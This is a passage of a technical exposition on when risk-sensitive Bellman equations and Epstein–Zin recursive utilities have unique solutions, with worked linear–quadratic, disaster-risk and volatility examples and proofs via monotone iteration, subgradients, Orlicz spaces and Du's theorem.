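Discounting raises the limit, but often only slightly. For a random walk (a = 1), the limit on θσ²q is 0.0026 at β = 0.9 and 0.000025 at β = 0.99, although the risk-neutral value is finite in both cases. Placing the discount factor inside the functional replaces θ with βθ. In the main example with β = 0.9, this raises the limit on θσ² from 0.108 to 0.120.

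### Iteration below and above the threshold

Value iteration keeps the guess quadratic, so we only need to follow p:

| Round | θσ² = 0.05, from 0 | θσ² = 0.05, from 9.9 | θσ² = 0.05, from 10.1 | θσ² = 0.12, from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.90 | 10.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 9.82 | 10.18 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.84 | 9.06 | 11.19 | 2.06 |
| 7 | 1.97 | 6.51 | 34.8 | 2.49 |
| 8 | 1.99 | 5.34 | infinite | 2.60 |
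| 20 | 2.00 | 2.00 | infinite | 5.70 |
| 21 | 2.00 | 2.00 | infinite | 9.11 |
| 22 | 2.00 | 2.00 | infinite | infinite |

Below the threshold, p converges to 2 from any starting value in [0, 10). If p starts above 10, it eventually reaches 1/(θσ²) = 20, and the next expectation is infinite. Each application of the operator multiplies small differences in p by 0.45/(1 − 0.05p)², which is 0.56 at p = 2 and 1.8 at p = 10. Nearby quadratic guesses therefore move closer together when p is below about 6.6 and farther apart when p is higher.

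Above the threshold, no non-negative fixed point exists, quadratic or otherwise. If V ≥ 0 were a fixed point, monotonicity would give V = TⁿV ≥ Tⁿ0 for every n, but Tⁿ0 is infinite from round 22 onwards. The same argument rules out any fixed point that is bounded below, because subtracting a constant M from the initial guess lowers the n-th iterate by only βⁿM. Below the threshold, the argument shows that iteration from zero converges to the smallest non-negative fixed point, which is also the value of the nested criterion.

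The breakdown is easy to miss. In the last column, the change in p shrinks to about 0.10 per round before growing again. At θσ² = 0.109, just above the threshold, the smallest change is about 0.006, so a solver that stops when p changes by less than 0.01 would report a solution even though none exists.

### How the larger solution sustains itself

The dual form of entropic risk explains the second solution. The adversary's best response to the guess px²/2 + k is to multiply both the mean ax and the variance of the next state by 1/(1 − θσ²p). This factor is 1.11 at p = 2 and 2 at p = 10. When the guess for future costs is high, the adversary gains more from a severe distortion than it loses to the penalty, and that distortion raises expected costs enough to match the guess.

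Under the distorted mean dynamics, the discounted squared distance from the origin changes by a factor of βa²/(1 − θσ²p)² each period. This factor equals the slope of the iteration, which is 0.56 at the smaller solution and 1.8 at the larger. The larger solution therefore relies on a model in which discounted costs grow without limit. Like the spurious solutions in the multiplicative model, it includes a future cost that is never incurred.

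Risk-seeking removes the second solution. If θσ² = −0.05, the denominator becomes 1 + 0.05p, so the right-hand side of the equation is concave in p and the only non-negative solution is p ≈ 1.71. No threshold exists for any θ < 0.

Nor does the problem require normal noise or quadratic costs. Al Ahdab and Leth consider a workload in which current tasks generate a Poisson number of new ones. For θ = 1, a cost of 0.1 per task and an average of half a new task per existing task, the slope λ of the value function satisfies

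λ = 0.1 + (exp(λ) − 1)/2.

The two solutions are λ ≈ 0.228 and λ ≈ 1.096. The model has no discounting, but a discounted problem gives the same equation if β times the average number of new tasks is one half. Every linear function has a finite exponential moment in this problem, yet the operator has two fixed points, or none if the cost per task rises above about 0.193. Finite exponential moments therefore ensure that the operator is well defined at a given guess, but not that it has exactly one fixed point.

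### Breakdown in risk-sensitive control

Control engineers have known about the threshold for decades. David Jacobson solved the undiscounted problem with linear dynamics, quadratic costs, normal noise and entropic risk in 1973. Xu, Gao and He (2024), in *Regret Bounds for Episodic Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Regulator*, restate the solution for noise with unit variance. At each step back from the horizon, the matrix P that describes future costs is replaced by

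P + θP(I − θP)⁻¹P,

which in one dimension is P/(1 − θP). The usual risk-neutral calculation then follows. The formula requires I − θP to be positive definite at every step. If θ is too large, the cost is infinite under every policy. The agent acts before the noise arrives, so no action can remove the tail that makes the exponential moment infinite.

Peter Whittle called this "neurotic breakdown", in which the agent is so pessimistic that all policies look infinitely bad. *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (2021) notes that this can happen even if every stage cost is finite. *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* (2019) describes the limit on θ using an adversary who chooses the noise for the whole run and incurs a quadratic penalty. If 1/(θσ²) is below the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that measures how strongly noise affects total cost,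 the adversary gains more from a larger disturbance than it loses to the penalty, and the objective is undefined. The paper also notes that bounded dynamics remove this limit.

Control can raise the threshold and eliminate the second solution. Add an action u to the scalar system, so that x′ = ax + u + w, at an extra cost of ru²/2. Minimising over u changes the equation to

p = q + βa²p / (1 − (θσ² − β/r)p), still with θσ²p < 1.

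With β = 0.9, a² = 0.5, q = 1 and r = 1, there is exactly one non-negative quadratic solution for every θσ² below 2/3, and none at or above 2/3. Without control, the limit on θσ² was 0.108. Control helps much less when its penalty r is large. With r = 100 and θσ² = 0.05, there are again two solutions, p ≈ 1.96 and p ≈ 12.46.

### Two examples from macroeconomics

Economists use the same operator to value uncertain consumption. Christensen (2021), in *Existence and uniqueness of recursive utilities without boundedness*, studies

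v(x) = β log E[ exp(v(x′) + αg′) ],

where g′ is the growth of log consumption over the next period. The function v is a consumer's continuation value after a change of scale by a negative constant, so it behaves like a cost. In this application α is negative, so low growth is costly. This is entropic risk with θ = 1 and the discount factor outside.

#### Stochastic volatility: no solution

Christensen simplifies a consumption model by Schorfheide, Song and Yaron (2018) in which the size of shocks to growth varies over time:

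g′ = ν + exp(h)η, h′ = μ + φh + τε.

Here η and ε are independent standard normal shocks, h is the logarithm of current volatility, and |φ| < 1. Averaging over η gives

v(h) = A + B exp(2h) + β log E[exp(v(h′))], with A = αβν and B = α²β/2.

Christensen proves that, for any α other than 0, no solution has a finite mean under the long-run distribution of h. Suppose v were a solution with a finite mean. By Jensen's inequality, replacing log E[exp(v)] with E[v] can only lower the right-hand side, so v is at least as large as the solution of the risk-neutral equation, which is at least A/(1 − β) + B exp(2h). Applying the original operator to this lower bound requires E[exp(B exp(2h′))]. This expectation is infinite because exp(2h′) is lognormal and has no exponential moment, so v would have to be infinite.

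In the linear–quadratic system, a small enough θ restores a solution, but no θ, however small, does so here, because the exponential moment is infinite for every B > 0. The risk-neutral equation has a finite solution throughout.

#### Rare disasters: two solutions

The second model comes from Wachter (2013) and from Bidder and Smith (2018). Consumption occasionally suffers disasters, whose number j′ in the next period has a Poisson distribution with mean h:

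g′ = ν + z′ + σε.

Given j′, the disaster term z′ is normal with mean mj′ and variance s²j′, where m < 0. The disaster rate h is always non-negative and follows an autoregressive gamma process with persistence φ, scale c and shape δ (c is a number here, not a cost function). The recursion becomes

v(h) = A + Bh + β log E[exp(v(h′))],

with A = αβν + α²βσ²/2 and B = β(exp(αm + α²s²/2) − 1). Trying v(h) = k + bh gives

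b = B + βφb / (1 − cb).

This is the equation for p from the linear–quadratic system, with B in place of q, βφ in place of βa², and c in place of θσ². Writing Q = 1 + cB − βφ, Christensen obtains two solutions if Q² > 4cB:

b₁ = (Q − √(Q² − 4cB)) / (2c), b₂ = (Q + √(Q² − 4cB)) / (2c),

each with its own constant kᵢ = (A − βδ log(1 − cbᵢ)) / (1 − β). The condition holds for the parameter values that Bidder and Smith use, so the second solution is present in a published, calibrated model. Iterating on affine functions leads to the first solution from any initial slope below b₂. From any slope above b₂, the tails become heavier each round until the expectation is infinite.

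### What truncation hides

A computer usually stores v on a bounded range of states. If h must stay between −H and H, every continuous guess is bounded and every exponential moment is finite. The contraction theorem for bounded costs then implies that the truncated volatility and disaster models each have exactly one bounded solution for every H.

In the volatility model, truncation creates a solution that the original model lacks. A special case shows how convincing it can look. Let h be independent from one period to the next, and set β = 0.9 and ν = 0, so that A = 0. Suppose B exp(2h) = 0.01 exp(0.6z), where z is standard normal. Then v(h) is this term plus a constant, which depends on where we truncate z:

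| Truncation, in standard deviations | Constant |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 15 | 0.11 |
| 16 | 130 |
| 20 | about 12,800 |

Doubling the range from 5 to 10 standard deviations, a common check on numerical accuracy, does not visibly change the constant. The constant increases only when the range includes shocks with a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰, and then it grows without limit as the range widens.

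One could reasonably argue that such shocks are physically impossible, so the truncated model and its answer of 0.11 are right. The bound is then part of the model and has to be stated and defended like any other assumption. The alternative is a distribution with thinner tails. Christensen shows that a unique solution exists without truncation, within a class of thin-tailed functions, if the variance follows the absolute value of a normal autoregressive process instead of the exponential of one. For disasters, it is enough to hold the variance of the disaster term fixed and let its mean grow slightly less than proportionally with the number of disasters. Christensen considers this change hard to detect in data because disasters are rare. Whether a unique solution exists can therefore depend on features of the tail that the data barely constrain.

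In the disaster model, truncation hides the second solution instead. Christensen proves that the truncated solution can exceed any fixed point of the original operator by at most

−(β/(1 − β)) · log(the lowest probability of remaining in the range for one more period),

where the minimum is over starting states in the range. If this probability approaches 1 as the range expands, the truncated solutions cannot converge to the larger fixed point. This is reassuring for anyone who wants the smaller solution, which is the limit of iteration from zero. But a stable numerical answer does not show that the original equation has only one solution, and someone who solves the equation for b by algebra could still pick the wrong root.

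### When unbounded values are harmless

Entropic risk causes much less trouble when gains, rather than costs, are unbounded. *Stochastic Optimal Growth Model with Risk Sensitive Preferences* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2015) studies an agent who divides income between consumption and investment, with production shocks that may be unbounded. Utility is non-negative and has no upper limit. In cost terms, v is at most 0, so exp(θv) never exceeds 1 and the operator is always finite.

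They also recover the contraction property. With a weight b that increases with income and E[b(x′)] ≤ αb(x) for every feasible investment, the operator contracts by αβ, exactly as in the risk-neutral case. The proof needs a substitute for subadditivity. In cost terms, v and −b both fall as income rises, and for two random variables that rise and fall together, the expected product of their exponentials is at least the product of the expectations. This gives

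ρ(v − d·b) ≥ ρ(v) + ρ(−d·b) ≥ ρ(v) − d E[b],

where the last step is Jensen's inequality. The difference between two evaluations is therefore at most d E[b], which is proportional to d.

A cautious agent acts as if an adversary had put more weight on bad outcomes. When gains are unbounded, these are the low-income states, where b is small, so caution reduces the influence of the unbounded region. When costs are unbounded, caution increases that region's influence. The uniqueness argument relies on bad outcomes occurring where b is small, so Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz prove uniqueness only among non-negative, continuous, concave and non-decreasing value functions (in terms of gains) with finite weighted norm.

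Ma, Stachurski and Wu (2026), in *Risk Sensitivity and Stationary Equilibrium in Incomplete Markets*, use bounded shocks instead. Their households save at a gross return R, cannot borrow, and receive labour income that takes finitely many values. Wealth has no upper limit, but next period's wealth is at most R times current wealth plus the highest income y. For the weight b(x) = x + L, this gives

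b(x′) ≤ M b(x) for every possible income,

provided that M is at least R and greater than 1, and L ≥ y/(M − 1). Two guesses that differ by d in the weighted norm then differ by at most dM b(x) at every possible next state. This bound is not random, so monotonicity and translation invariance are enough, as they were for bounded costs. The operator contracts by βM. If βR < 1, we can choose M below 1/β, so there is a unique value function within their growth class for every degree of risk sensitivity.

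The guarantee can be weak in practice. With β = 0.96 and R = 1.03, M must lie between 1.03 and 1.0417. Choosing M = 1.04 gives a contraction factor of 0.9984, which guarantees a tenfold reduction in error only after about 1,440 rounds. This choice also requires L to be at least 25 times the highest income.

Uniqueness matters for the paper's main question of how risk sensitivity affects saving. In the risk-neutral case, the condition for optimal saving involves only consumption. With risk sensitivity, it also involves probabilities weighted by exp(θv), so a second value function could imply a different saving policy. Ma and colleagues find that greater risk sensitivity can reduce saving when income is persistent, contrary to an earlier published result. Because the value function is unique in their class, this finding cannot come from switching between two solutions of the same equation.

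Neither approach covers costs that are unbounded above and driven by unbounded noise, as in the linear–quadratic system. For these problems, Christensen uses a condition on the tails instead of contraction.

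## How is uniqueness proved when the operator is not a contraction?

The entropic operator may not be a contraction when costs and shocks are unbounded, but it is still monotone, and for θ > 0 it is convex. Monotonicity and convexity can be enough to rule out a second fixed point.

### Curves that cross the diagonal

An increasing function f of one variable has a fixed point wherever its graph crosses the diagonal. Suppose f is concave and starts above the diagonal. The straight line from its starting point to any crossing stays above the diagonal until that crossing, and because f is concave, its graph never falls below the line between those two points. So f cannot have crossed the diagonal earlier. Since this is true of every crossing, f crosses at most once.

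An increasing convex curve can cross twice. In the linear–quadratic example of the previous section, the coefficient p changes each round according to

f(p) = 1 + 0.45p/(1 − 0.05p),

which crosses the diagonal at p = 2 and p = 10. We can rule out a second crossing by looking at the end of the interval. If a convex curve ends below the diagonal, the mirror image of the argument above leaves room for only one crossing. Since f(9) ≈ 8.36, there is one crossing between 0 and 9. The test fails on the interval from 0 to 12, because f(12) = 14.5.

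The slope at a crossing provides another test. A convex curve lies on or above all its tangents. If the slope at a crossing is below 1, the tangent is above the diagonal everywhere to the left, so the curve is too and there is no lower crossing. The upper of two crossings must therefore have a slope of at least 1. Here the slope is about 0.56 at p = 2 and 1.8 at p = 10. Both tests carry over to operators on functions.

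### Existence by monotone iteration

Suppose T is monotone and continuous, and some function U satisfies T U ≤ U. Applying T repeatedly then gives a decreasing sequence U ≥ T U ≥ T²U ≥ …. If some function L lies below the whole sequence, the sequence has a limit, which is a fixed point because T is continuous. Similarly, starting from a function L with T L ≥ L gives an increasing sequence, which converges to a fixed point if some function bounds it from above. Leonid Kantorovich used this method in 1939, and Mark Krasnosel'skii developed it in the 1960s. Krasnosel'skii assumed that T maps every function between L and U back into that range, but Christensen points out that the method doesn't require this.

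The method requires a norm in which bounded monotone sequences converge, such as the mean absolute value or another norm based on averages. The supremum norm lacks this property. For example, the functions min(|x|/n, 1) decrease to zero in every state as n grows, but their largest value is always 1.

If T L ≥ L and T U ≤ U, every fixed point between L and U lies between the limits of the sequences TⁿL and TⁿU. Uniqueness in that range therefore means the two limits are equal.

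### Uniqueness from the linearised operator

The counterpart of a tangent is a subgradient. A linear operator D is a subgradient of T at v if

T g ≥ T v + D(g − v) for every g.

The spectral radius of D, the limit of ‖Dⁿ‖^(1/n), corresponds to the slope. It is the long-run growth factor per application of D. If it is below 1, Dⁿg shrinks to zero for every g.

Christensen states the resulting test: if T has a monotone subgradient with spectral radius below 1 at each of its fixed points, it has at most one fixed point. To prove this, let v and v′ be fixed points, let D be the subgradient at v, and write d = v′ − v. Then

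d = T v′ − T v ≥ D d.

Since D is monotone, applying it to both sides of d ≥ Dd gives Dd ≥ D²d, and repeating this gives d ≥ Dⁿd for every n. Dⁿd converges to zero as n grows, so d ≥ 0 and therefore v′ ≥ v. Swapping the two fixed points gives v ≥ v′, so they are equal. For a concave operator, the same proof works with all the inequalities reversed.

The proof also covers the case where only one fixed point passes the test. Christensen calls a fixed point v stable if the spectral radius at v is below 1. Every other fixed point is then at least as large as v, so a convex operator has at most one stable fixed point, and it is the smallest of the fixed points.

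### The tilted expectation in entropic risk

For a fixed policy, let T v = c + βρ_θ(v), with θ > 0. Let E_v be the expectation under the distribution that the adversary picks in the dual form of entropic risk, which tilts the probabilities towards costly states in proportion to exp(θv(s′)). By Jensen's inequality,

ρ_θ(g) − ρ_θ(v) = (1/θ) log E_v[exp(θ(g − v))] ≥ E_v[g − v],

so βE_v is a subgradient of T at v. Uniqueness therefore depends on whether discounting outpaces growth in this distorted model.

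In the linear–quadratic example, the spectral radius of the operator's derivative on quadratic functions is below 1 only at the smaller solution. It is 0.9 at that solution, because constants shrink most slowly, and 1.8 at the larger one.

Computing the spectral radius at a fixed point usually requires knowing the fixed point. Christensen avoids this requirement by finding a class of functions in which every possible tilt is mild enough.

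### Functions with thin tails

Suppose that, under the fixed policy, the state has a stationary distribution, which stays the same from one period to the next. For r ≥ 1, let H_r be the set of functions f for which

E[exp(|f(s)/k|^r)] is finite for every k > 0,

where s has the stationary distribution. The exponential Orlicz space of order r requires this only for some k, and H_r is known as its heart. The norm of f is the smallest k that brings the expectation down to 2 or less. A larger r demands thinner tails. If the state is normal, H_r contains all linear functions for r below 2, but no H_r contains x², because exp(x²/k) has an infinite expectation when k is small.

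Christensen's theorem concerns the equation v = β log E[exp(v(s′) + αu)], where u is the growth of utility from one period to the next. The entropic Bellman equation for a fixed policy takes this form if we replace v with θ(v − c) and αu with θc(s′). In terms of costs, the theorem then gives the following results for every β below 1 and every θ > 0:

- If c is in H_r for some r ≥ 1, the Bellman equation has a solution in H_r.
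- If r > 1, this solution is the only one in H_s for each s above 1 and up to r.
- If r > 1, it is also the smallest solution in H₁ and the only stable one there.

Existence follows from monotone iteration. Translated into costs, Christensen's bounds place the solution V between two sums:

c₀ + Σ βⁿ E[cₙ] ≤ V ≤ c₀ + Σ βⁿ ρ_θ/(1−β)(cₙ), with n running from 1 to infinity.

The lower bound is the risk-neutral value. The upper bound comes from evaluating each future cost separately, given today's information, with the risk parameter raised from θ to θ/(1 − β). At β = 0.99 this parameter is 100 times larger, which is why the proof requires finite exponential moments at every scale.

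For example, let the cost be x and the next state x′ = 0.5x + w, where w is standard normal, with β = 0.9 and θ = 1. The solution is 1.82x + 14.9, which lies between the lower bound 1.82x and the upper bound 1.82x + 58.1.

### Why any amount of discounting is enough

Without a tilt, averaging over a stationary process cannot increase the Orlicz norm, so the spectral radius of the discounted expectation is β. With a tilt, n applications of βE_v multiply a function by βⁿ and by n probability ratios. If v is in H_r with r > 1, very large ratios are rare, and Christensen shows that the n ratios together raise the relevant exponential moments by at most a factor of about exp(K n^(r/(r−1))), for some constant K.

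The Orlicz norm depends on how far a function must be scaled down to bring its exponential moment to 2, so it grows roughly with the logarithm of that moment. The norm after n applications is therefore at most proportional to

βⁿ n^(r/(r−1)).

The power of n grows more slowly than βⁿ shrinks, so the spectral radius is below 1 for every β below 1. The power is n³ when r = 1.5. The exponent grows without bound as r approaches 1, and the argument fails at r = 1.

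This proves uniqueness but does not guarantee fast convergence. At β = 0.99, n³βⁿ rises to about 1.3 million before falling, and drops below 1 only after about 2,300 periods.

### Which models pass the test

Christensen checks the condition on utility growth in several models of consumption:

| Model | The condition holds for |
|---|---|
| Linear dynamics with normal shocks | every r below 2 |
| Linear dynamics and normal shocks that depend on one of finitely many regimes | every r below 2 |
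| Variance equal to the absolute value of a normal autoregressive process | every r below 4/3 |
| Disasters with a fixed variance and a mean effect proportional to j^ς, where j is their number and ½ ≤ ς < 1 | every r below 1/ς |
| Disasters in the original model | no r |
| Lognormal volatility | no r |

The last two rows are the models from the previous section, one with two solutions and one with none. In the disaster model, the disaster rate has a gamma distribution, whose exponential moments are finite only at small scales.

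The regime-switching result needs a further condition if the state has several dimensions. Christensen requires the dynamics in each regime to be stable, meaning all eigenvalues of the transition matrix are inside the unit circle. This is not enough, because alternating between two stable matrices can amplify the state, which cannot happen with a single state variable. For example, the matrices with rows (0.5, 2), (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0), (2, 0.5) each have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue, but their product has an eigenvalue of about 4.5. Even occasional runs of such alternation can produce heavy tails.

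The same approach works if the agent cannot observe the regime and has to infer it from past growth. The thin-tail condition then applies to observed growth, which follows a mixture of normal distributions in the standard model.

Even in the linear model with normal shocks, uniqueness depends on the restriction to thin-tailed functions. In the example with cost x, the quadratic v(x) = 0.39x² − x + 26.7 also solves the Bellman equation. The expectation of exp(v(x′)) is finite given any current state, because the conditional variance of x′ is 1. But it is infinite under the stationary distribution, whose variance is 1.33, so v is outside every H_r. The quadratic solution is also larger than the linear one in every state, and under its tilted probabilities the state more than doubles each period on average. Montrucchio and Stanca (2026), in *Uniqueness of Recursive Utility with Unbounded Consumption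 and Non-Expected Utility*, find a second solution of this kind in a calibrated model of US consumption by Bansal and Yaron.

The theorem does not rule out other solutions in H₁, but they must be unstable and at least as large as V in every state. Christensen's convergence result implies that value iteration still converges to V from any starting guess in the class that lies below the upper bound, including the risk-neutral value.

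### Tests at the edge of an interval

Yihong Du proved in 1990 that looking at the end of the interval also works for operators. Let L ≤ U be two functions, and suppose a monotone operator T maps the functions between them into the same range. As *Dynamic Programming* (2024) states the theorem for finitely many states, T has a unique fixed point in the range, and iteration converges to it from any start there, under any of these conditions:

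- T is concave, and T L > L in every state.
- T is concave, and T L ≥ L + δ(U − L) for some δ > 0.
- T is convex, and T U < U in every state.
- T is convex, and T U ≤ U − δ(U − L) for some δ > 0.

*Economic Networks* (2022) relaxes the first condition by requiring only that some iterate TⁿL exceed L in every state. This helps when applying T once raises the value in only a few states and the increase takes several more iterations to reach the rest.

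With infinitely many states, the strict inequalities must hold in a stronger sense. The difference U − T U must be in the interior of the cone of non-negative functions, meaning that every function close enough to it is also non-negative. Under the supremum norm, the difference must therefore stay above some positive constant. Under the mean absolute value, the cone has no interior, because a change of arbitrarily small norm can make any positive function negative on a set of small probability. Montrucchio and Stanca therefore cannot use this form of Du's theorem.

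The conditions with δ do not require an interior. *Existence and Uniqueness of Recursive Utility Models in L_p* (O'Neil, 2020) uses them for functions with a finite p-th moment. On a compact state space, the continuous functions in the proof have a positive minimum and a finite maximum, so a suitable δ exists. On an unbounded space, the gap must be checked directly.

In 2019, Massimo Marinacci and Luigi Montrucchio showed that a weaker condition is enough. If T is monotone and concave, it has only one fixed point in the interval when no fixed point lies on the interval's lower perimeter. The lower perimeter contains the functions v for which (v − L)/(U − L) has an infimum of zero, so that v touches L or comes arbitrarily close to it relative to U − L. If T is convex instead of concave, the condition is that no fixed point lies on the upper perimeter, where (U − v)/(U − L) has an infimum of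 zero.

The convex case has a short proof when iteration from U converges to the greatest fixed point V. Let w be any other fixed point in the interval. Since V is not on the upper perimeter, there is a λ between 0 and 1 with U − V ≥ λ(U − L) ≥ λ(U − w), or equivalently V ≤ (1 − λ)U + λw. Applying T n times and using convexity gives

V ≤ (1 − λ)TⁿU + λw.

As n grows, TⁿU approaches V, so V ≤ (1 − λ)V + λw and therefore V ≤ w. Since V is the greatest fixed point, w ≤ V as well, so V = w.

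This settles a question that the thin-tail theorem leaves open in the linear–quadratic example, where the quadratic cost is outside every H_r. Take β = 0.9, σ² = 1 and θ = 0.05, and let L = 0 and U = 2.5x² + 60. Then

T U = 2x² + 56.6,

which is at least 5 per cent below U in every state. The solution x² + 9.5 is therefore the only fixed point between 0 and U, quadratic or otherwise. The same calculation works for any U = px²/2 + K with p between 2 and 10, provided that K is large enough. A limit on the rate of growth cannot separate the two solutions, but a limit on the coefficient of x² can.

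A failed edge test can also leave uniqueness undecided. In a version of the disaster model with gains, Montrucchio and Stanca prove that a solution exists, but the lower-perimeter condition fails because the value of future consumption relative to current consumption approaches zero as disaster risk rises. Their general theorem therefore does not determine whether the solution is unique.

### The Thompson metric

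An operator that is not a contraction in one metric may be a contraction in another. For positive functions v and w, the Thompson distance is log q, where q ≥ 1 is the smallest number such that w/q ≤ v ≤ qw in every state. Suppose T is monotone and, for some κ below 1, satisfies T(λv) ≤ λ^κ T v for every λ > 1. Then v ≤ qw implies T v ≤ q^κ T w, so T multiplies the Thompson distance by at most κ. Montrucchio and Stanca show that this approach works on a bounded range for a concave, monotone operator whose output never falls below a positive constant. *Dynamic Programming with Recursive Preferences* (2018) also cites work on incentive-constrained problems where a reformulated Bellman operator contracts in a similar metric.

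This argument does not apply to entropic risk with θ > 0, which is convex in v, so doubling v more than doubles its risk evaluation. The two linear–quadratic solutions are both fixed points of T, so T leaves the finite Thompson distance between them unchanged.

Exponentiating the values restores the contraction. If y = exp(θv), the Bellman equation for a fixed policy becomes

y(s) = exp(θc(s)) · (E[y(s′)])^β.

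Multiplying y by λ multiplies the right-hand side by λ^β, so the operator on y contracts the Thompson distance by a factor of β. In the original values, this distance is θ‖v − w‖, so we have recovered the contraction in the supremum norm. The functions v and w can now be unbounded as long as their difference is bounded.

Montrucchio and Stanca use this idea to prove uniqueness separately within many classes of functions. In terms of costs, if T z − z is bounded for some reference function z, then exactly one fixed point has a bounded difference from z. But the solutions x² + 9.5 and 5x² + 62.4 both satisfy this condition when each is its own reference function, so the result does not identify which one is the value of the policy.

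### Adding a choice of actions

Christensen's theorem applies to a process without actions. Minimising over actions preserves concavity, so it causes no difficulty for θ < 0. However, it can destroy convexity, which invalidates the arguments that rely on convexity for θ > 0.

The subgradient proof still works under a stronger condition. Let V and W be fixed points of T, let π pick the minimising actions at V, and let D be the subgradient of T_π at W. Since T_π W ≥ T W = W,

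V = T_π V ≥ T_π W + D(V − W) ≥ W + D(V − W).

If D has a spectral radius below 1, V ≥ W follows as before. To prove that V = W, we also need W ≥ V, so the same condition must hold with the two fixed points swapped. That is, the spectral radius must be below 1 at each fixed point under the policy that is best at the other. Thin tails can ensure this, but each policy has its own stationary distribution and hence its own Orlicz space, so the proof needs a class of functions that works for both policies.

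Testing each solution only under its own policy does not prove uniqueness. Suppose the agent in the linear–quadratic example can stop at any time for a stopping cost of 6x². Never stopping has a value of x² + 9.5, so the optimal value is no higher than that. But 6x² is also a fixed point. If next period's value is 6x′², continuing has a value of 7.25x² + 8.2, which is worse than stopping now in every state. Under the policy of always stopping, future values do not matter, so the subgradient is zero and this solution appears stable. The policy of continuing fails the test at this solution because its tilted dynamics multiply the discounted value of x² by 2.8 each period.

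Policy iteration that starts from always stopping never leaves that policy, even though continuing forever would cost far less when x is large. Value iteration from zero instead converges to the smallest non-negative fixed point.

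## When does Epstein–Zin recursive utility exist, and when is it unique?

Economists mostly use risk-sensitive recursions to value a stream of consumption. They maximise gains. They usually take the consumption process as given, so the question is whether the equation for its utility has exactly one solution.

### A recursion with two preference parameters

In 1989 Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin proposed the recursion

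V = [ (1 − β)C^r + β R(V′)^r ]^(1/r), with r = 1 − 1/ψ,

where C is current consumption and V′ is next period's utility. The certainty equivalent R, which goes back to work by David Kreps and Evan Porteus in 1978, is a power mean:

R(V′) = ( E[V′^(1−γ)] )^(1/(1−γ)).

The parameter γ is relative risk aversion, and ψ is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how willingly the agent shifts consumption between dates. Under expected discounted utility, γ must equal 1/ψ, so an agent who dislikes risk must also dislike uneven consumption over time. The recursion allows the two parameters to vary separately.

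As ψ approaches 1, the recursion becomes V = C^(1−β) R(V′)^β. With g′ = log(C′/C), the variable v = (1 − γ) log(V/C) satisfies v = β log E[exp(v′ + (1 − γ)g′)]. This is the entropic equation that Christensen studies, so the results on entropic risk apply at unit elasticity.

At other elasticities, the supremum-norm proof fails because the power mean is not translation invariant. With γ = 2, equally likely outcomes of 1 and 3 have a certainty equivalent of 1.5. Adding 10 to both outcomes raises it by 10.42, to 11.92. The step that combines current consumption with the certainty equivalent R(V′) can also expand distances. With ψ = ½, a small increase in R(V′) raises V by up to 1/β times as much, so Blackwell's discounting condition fails.

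The power mean is positively homogeneous, however, so we can divide the whole recursion by consumption. The ratio u = V/C satisfies

u = [ (1 − β) + β R(u′C′/C)^r ]^(1/r),

which depends on consumption only through its growth.

Suppose there is no uncertainty and consumption grows by a factor G every period. A constant u then satisfies u^r = (1 − β)/(1 − βG^r), which requires βG^r < 1, the condition for the sum of βⁿCₙ^r to be finite. If ψ is above 1, r is positive and the sum is infinite when consumption grows too quickly. If ψ is below 1, r is negative, so low consumption makes C^r large. The sum is then infinite when consumption shrinks too quickly, and utility falls to zero. At β = 0.95, growth must be below 10.8 per cent a period for ψ = 2, while for ψ = ½ consumption must not shrink by 5 per cent or more a period.

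### An exact test on a compact state space

Borovička and Stachurski (2019), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Existence and Uniqueness of Recursive Utilities*, extend this condition to random growth. They replace G with the risk-adjusted long-run growth factor

G = lim R(Cₙ/C₀)^(1/n) as n → ∞,

and define the test value

Λ = βG^(1−1/ψ).

Their theorem assumes that consumption growth depends on a Markov state that stays in a compact set and whose transition density is continuous and positive after some number of steps. Growth can still be unbounded, because it may also depend on independent shocks. If Λ < 1, there is exactly one solution among positive functions of the state for which (V/C)^(1−γ) has a finite mean, and iteration converges to it from any function in this class. If Λ ≥ 1, there is no solution. So if iteration converges to a function in the class from even one starting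 point, that function is the only solution.

With finitely many states, G comes from a matrix K. Its entry for a move from state x to state y is the probability of that move times the mean of (C′/C)^(1−γ) when it happens. Applying K n times to a vector of ones gives the expected value of (Cₙ/C₀)^(1−γ) from each starting state. These expectations eventually grow or shrink by a factor equal to the spectral radius of K, which is its largest eigenvalue in absolute value. Therefore

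G = (spectral radius of K)^(1/(1−γ)).

Borovička and Stachurski apply this formula to a model by Johannes and colleagues (2016) with two growth regimes. At γ = 10, the matrix has rows (0.873, 0.069) and (0.160, 0.822). Its largest eigenvalue is 0.956, and raising this to the power −1/9 gives G ≈ 1.005. With β = 0.998 and ψ = 1.5, Λ is about 0.9997, so a unique solution exists. Borovička and Stachurski print 0.99567, which does not match their formula and parameters. With β = 0.999 and ψ = 1.97, Λ is 1.0015 and no solution exists.

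The proof uses Du's theorem for concave and convex operators. After a change of variable, the recursion is always either concave or convex, and Λ < 1 ensures that it meets the theorem's condition at the edge of the interval.

Utilities become very large near the boundary. In a discretised model with average growth of 0.2 per cent a month, Borovička and Stachurski find that the mean ratio of wealth to monthly consumption rises from 2,423 at ψ = 1.68 to 12,841 at ψ = 2.84 and 3.6 million at ψ = 3.42. A unique solution can therefore exist but imply economically absurd values.

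### Why only the long run matters

The exponent 1/n in the definition of G removes the effect of temporary fluctuations. Suppose consumption is τⁿXₙ, where the Xₙ are independent draws from a bounded positive distribution. The risk-adjusted value of Xₙ/X₀ is the same for every n, so its n-th root tends to 1. Then G = τ, so risk aversion does not affect whether a solution exists.

An earlier, stricter condition by Fernando Alvarez and Urban Jermann requires the operator to contract in a single step. Take τ = 1.05, β = 0.95, ψ = 2 and γ = 2, and let X be 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability. When X is 0.9, the certainty equivalent of next period's consumption is 15.5 per cent above current consumption, so the one-step factor is 0.95 × √1.155 ≈ 1.02 and the condition fails. But growth this fast can't continue, and Λ = 0.95 × √1.05 ≈ 0.97, so a unique solution exists.

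Persistent fluctuations do affect G. In a model by Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron, expected growth follows a slow autoregressive process. With their parameters, this process accounts for about 4 per cent of the variance of growth over one month but 81 per cent of its long-run variance per month. Raising γ from 7.5 to 12.5 lowers G from 1.00045 to 0.99964.

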